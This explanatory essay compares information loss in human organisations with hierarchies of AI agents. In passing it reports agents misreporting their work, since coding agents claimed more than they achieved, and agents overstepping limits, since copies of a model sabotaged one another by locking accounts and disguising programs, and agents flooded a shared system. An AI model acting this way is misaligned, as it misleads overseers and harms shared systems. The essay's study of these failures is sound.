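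In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the I-PASS handover programme. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Oral handovers took no longer than before.

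The study had no separate control group, and the programme also included training, observation and a publicity campaign, so the results can't be credited to the format alone. It is still unusually good evidence because it measured harm to patients as well as the quality of the handover. The synthesis step is the part most worth copying. Many subagents can't ask a question before they finish, but an orchestrator could require each one to restate its brief before starting work. This would catch misreadings of the brief, but it would catch a missing requirement only if the orchestrator noticed the gap in the restatement.

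### Whether officers act as their commander intended

Armies face a harder version of the problem, because conditions change after orders are given. After the Vietnam War, the US Army adopted *mission orders*. *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (The American Interest, 2013) describes a system in which senior commanders concentrate on strategy and operations and delegate as much of the implementation as possible to the lowest levels. A mission order includes the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result, so an officer who finds that the plan no longer fits can improvise towards that result.

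Shattuck (2000), in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested how well a written statement of purpose guides subordinates. US Army company commanders studied an order from their own battalion commander and then faced events the order hadn't anticipated. Their responses matched what the battalion commander wanted in only 34% of cases. A response that doesn't match may still be sensible, so the other 66% isn't a failure rate for the operation. But most responses didn't match even though the officers had the written statement, shared their commander's training and doctrine, and often knew the commander personally.

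A subagent built on the orchestrator's model might be better at guessing what the orchestrator means. In the recall experiment by Hsu and colleagues, agents repeated the previous agent's judgment more often when both used the same model. But sharing a model can't give the subagent a fact it wasn't told. GPT-5 sent a copy of itself to find the date of a song instead of a novel, and the copy had no way to know that the user meant a book.

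Stating the purpose still takes very little effort. If the pricing brief in the supplier comparison explained that the company's lawyers insist on EU storage, the subagent would have a reason not to weigh supplier C's location against its low price.

### How doubts about Columbia's wing were lost

In a real accident, it is hard to tell whether information was lost through an honest mistake or because people were afraid to report it. When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model that its makers had checked only against much smaller fragments. One of the engineers' slides had a reassuring headline about the test data, but figures near the bottom showed that the foam was about 640 times the volume of the test pieces.

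A manager then summarised the analysis for the senior team running the mission, which heard the conclusion but little about the assumptions behind it. The damaged wing failed during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that explanations and supporting information drop out as an analysis moves up from engineers to senior managers. It thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

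This part of the comparison could apply to agents. A subagent could put the reassuring result in the first line of its report and the caveat in the last, and an orchestrator could then keep only the first line.

The Board also described causes that have no obvious equivalent among agents. Some engineers said they hadn't pressed their concerns because they expected ridicule from colleagues and managers. Managers failed to act on requests for pictures of the wing, and engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have to prove it was safe. A better slide might have preserved the engineers' doubts, but it would not have given anyone the confidence to press them.

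### Wentworth's argument against splitting problems

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has used the failures of human organisations to argue against factored cognition, including Christiano's HCH. He thinks these schemes will fail for the same reasons bureaucracies do, and that selfishness isn't the main reason. In his experience, start-ups of around 20 people had plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed.

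Wentworth believes that the scarce resource is a good way to divide a problem. People seldom find a new, clean division, and a poor one leaves an important consideration out of every part. Boeing, for example, had suppliers around the world build major sections of its 787 airliner and expected them to deliver finished assemblies. Spinellis recounts in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026) that the programme ended up nearly three years late because fitting the sections together was harder than expected and Boeing was less able to see and fix problems where they arose. Boeing also blamed the number of other innovations it had attempted at the same time.

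Wentworth argues that some judgments can't be delegated at all. A person who doesn't know a subject can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, and asking a second expert to choose doesn't help, because that expert has to be chosen too. If the person at the top states the question badly, nobody below can correct it, because only that person knows what they meant.

He also expects large trees to favour persuasive messages over true ones. If thousands of well-meaning members each decide which answers are worth sending up, the answers that reach the top will be the ones people find hardest to ignore, so a false alarm may get through more easily than a dull fact.

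Critics reply that groups achieve things individuals can't, and that large companies exist because the gains from dividing work outweigh the losses to bureaucracy. Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, such as assembly-line work, but he points out that a group can also get more done because its members work more hours in total. Factored cognition has to succeed when nobody does more than a small piece, so a single piece that can't be divided safely may be enough to make it fail.

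Another reply is that in economic theories of the firm, most inefficiency comes from members who want different things, whereas copies of one person or one model could all want the same thing. If they did, the record of real companies would be a poor guide. Wentworth answers that even people with identical goals need to find out what each of them knows and which contributions were useful. Prices, for example, help a group do this even when its members trust each other completely.

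The critics also point out that copies of an AI agent are cheap, so a tree of them could spend 99% of its effort on checking. It could give the original question, unaltered, to many teams that criticise each other's work, and let any member look back up the tree for context. No company could afford to do this with human staff. Wentworth objects that somebody still has to know what to check for, and that watching the tree at work won't reveal questions nobody thought to ask.

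Experiments with agents support parts of both positions. The orchestrator that split a simple Minecraft task among three subagents and the one that looked up oil filter caps before identifying the vehicle both divided the work badly, and self-interest doesn't explain either failure. But letting agents look back at the original problem helped a great deal, as the critics would predict. Adding more agents helped less. In Checkers Jumping, extra votes from copies of one model repeatedly confirmed the same wrong move.

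### What agents have in place of colleagues

Agents have some advantages over employees. The software can store every page a subagent read and every command it ran, whereas a manager can't inspect a subordinate's memory. A developer can give a new message format to every agent at once, while the I-PASS hospitals had to train their doctors.

Organisations also depend on informal contacts. Downs thought leaders need duplicate channels, and ways to bypass the ranks in between, so they can check how distorted the official reports are. An executive may hear from an old colleague that a project is in trouble, or ask a junior engineer over lunch. In a typical hierarchy of agents, the only channels are the ones the designer built. A subagent that finds something alarming can put it in its report, but if the agent above leaves it out, the subagent has no other way to pass it on.

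Agents usually lack a shared past as well. An experienced manager knows that one analyst exaggerates and another is careful, and reads their reports accordingly. Spinellis notes that agents don't normally keep reliable memories of past work or absorb the informal knowledge that organisations often rely on. Anthropic similarly points out that an agent has no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers it. Software could record which agents' reports had proved accurate, but if all the subagents are copies of one model, their records won't help the orchestrator choose between them.

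The habit of objecting may be the greatest loss. A conscientious employee who receives an absurd instruction will often hesitate or ask whether the boss meant it. Spinellis thinks an agent is much less likely to do this, even when the instruction is formally correct but makes no sense for the organisation. This fits the experiments in which agents seldom asked about missing requirements. Spinellis adds that people have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in each other, but not to spot fluent reasoning that starts from a false premise.

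Copies of the same model don't necessarily share a goal. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately and began to sabotage their work. Some agents locked the others' accounts or disguised their own programs as another agent's. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

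An orchestrator can cause a milder version of this conflict by accident. If it tells one copy of a model to find the cheapest solution and another to find the most secure, the two copies have different objectives during the task. The reply to Wentworth that copies share a goal therefore holds only if their briefs give them the same goal.

### When every copy makes the same choice

People in an organisation differ in background and temperament, so one person can often see another's mistake. Copies of a model with similar instructions tend to do the same thing. In a writers' workshop that Anthropic ran, agents in several runs independently titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When a group of agents had to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar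 failures, even though they could have warned each other.

Identical choices can also bring down a shared system. In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that retried up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Both tests gave agents almost identical situations. The subagents in a hierarchy have different briefs and read different material, which should make them more varied, but they probably still overlook the same things. If one copy of a model overlooks backups when it reads "customer data", a reviewer built on the same model may overlook them too.

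### Facts that only one member knows

Agents do share one well-known weakness of human groups, the tendency to discuss what every member already knows. In human groups, members either don't mention the facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. Psychologists test for this with a *hidden profile*, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among individual members.

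In Anthropic's scattered-facts experiment, a test of this kind, groups of every model except Mythos 5 usually failed to vote for the right option, much as human groups do. These agents had no status to protect, so the failure can occur without office politics.

An orchestrator doesn't take a vote, but it can still give common knowledge too much weight. If three subagents mention a supplier's good reputation and only one mentions that the supplier keeps backups in Virginia, the orchestrator reads the reassuring fact three times and the decisive one once. It would help if the orchestrator asked each subagent for findings the others are unlikely to have.

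Telling agents to trust a lone voice would create a different problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes and make similar decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Agents need to believe a lone dissenter in one test and doubt an unreliable source in the other, so no general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical will improve results on both.

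Human institutions make trust conditional. A court discounts testimony from a witness with something to gain but protects a lone witness, and a scientific journal weighs an author's claims against those of a critical reviewer. Agents have no such institutions yet, and the nearest substitute in a hierarchy is evidence. For example, an orchestrator that can read the contract clause a subagent quotes doesn't have to rely on the subagent being trustworthy.

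### Which human findings carry over

A finding about people is more likely to apply to agents if it also appears when people have no reason to distort anything. The table lists the main findings about people beside the closest evidence from agents.

| Finding about people | Does it depend on self-interest? | Closest evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Retelling corrupts names and numbers | No, but it depends on human memory | A strong model kept at least 97% of stated facts over six hops |
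| The reliability of a claim disappears before the claim does | No | When space was short, summaries lost limits on the use of information before they lost useful facts |
| Groups overlook facts that one member holds | No | Most models failed most hidden-profile decisions |
| A written original protects information | No | Agents recovered from errors more often when they could see the original problem |
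| Officials make their reports flattering | Yes, in Downs's theory | Coding agents often claimed more than they had achieved |
| Officials bend orders to their own benefit | Yes, in Downs's theory | No clear equivalent, though copies with conflicting tasks sabotaged each other |

The comparison is hardest to judge for flattering reports. Downs explained them by ambition, which agents don't have. But if training rewards an agent for appearing to finish, the agent can produce the same reports, and the orchestrator has the same reason to distrust them. Downs's theory may therefore predict an agent's behaviour even though its explanation doesn't apply to agents.

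The experiment by Graeber and colleagues suggests a way to test which explanation is right. Their speakers left out reliability because it didn't come to mind, and a reminder on the screen closed the gap. Researchers could similarly remind subagents to state how sure they are and what they failed to check. If the overstated claims disappear, the agents had merely left out their uncertainty, and a better report format would fix most of the problem. If the claims persist, the developer would have to change what training rewards or check the evidence independently, as an auditor does with a company's accounts.
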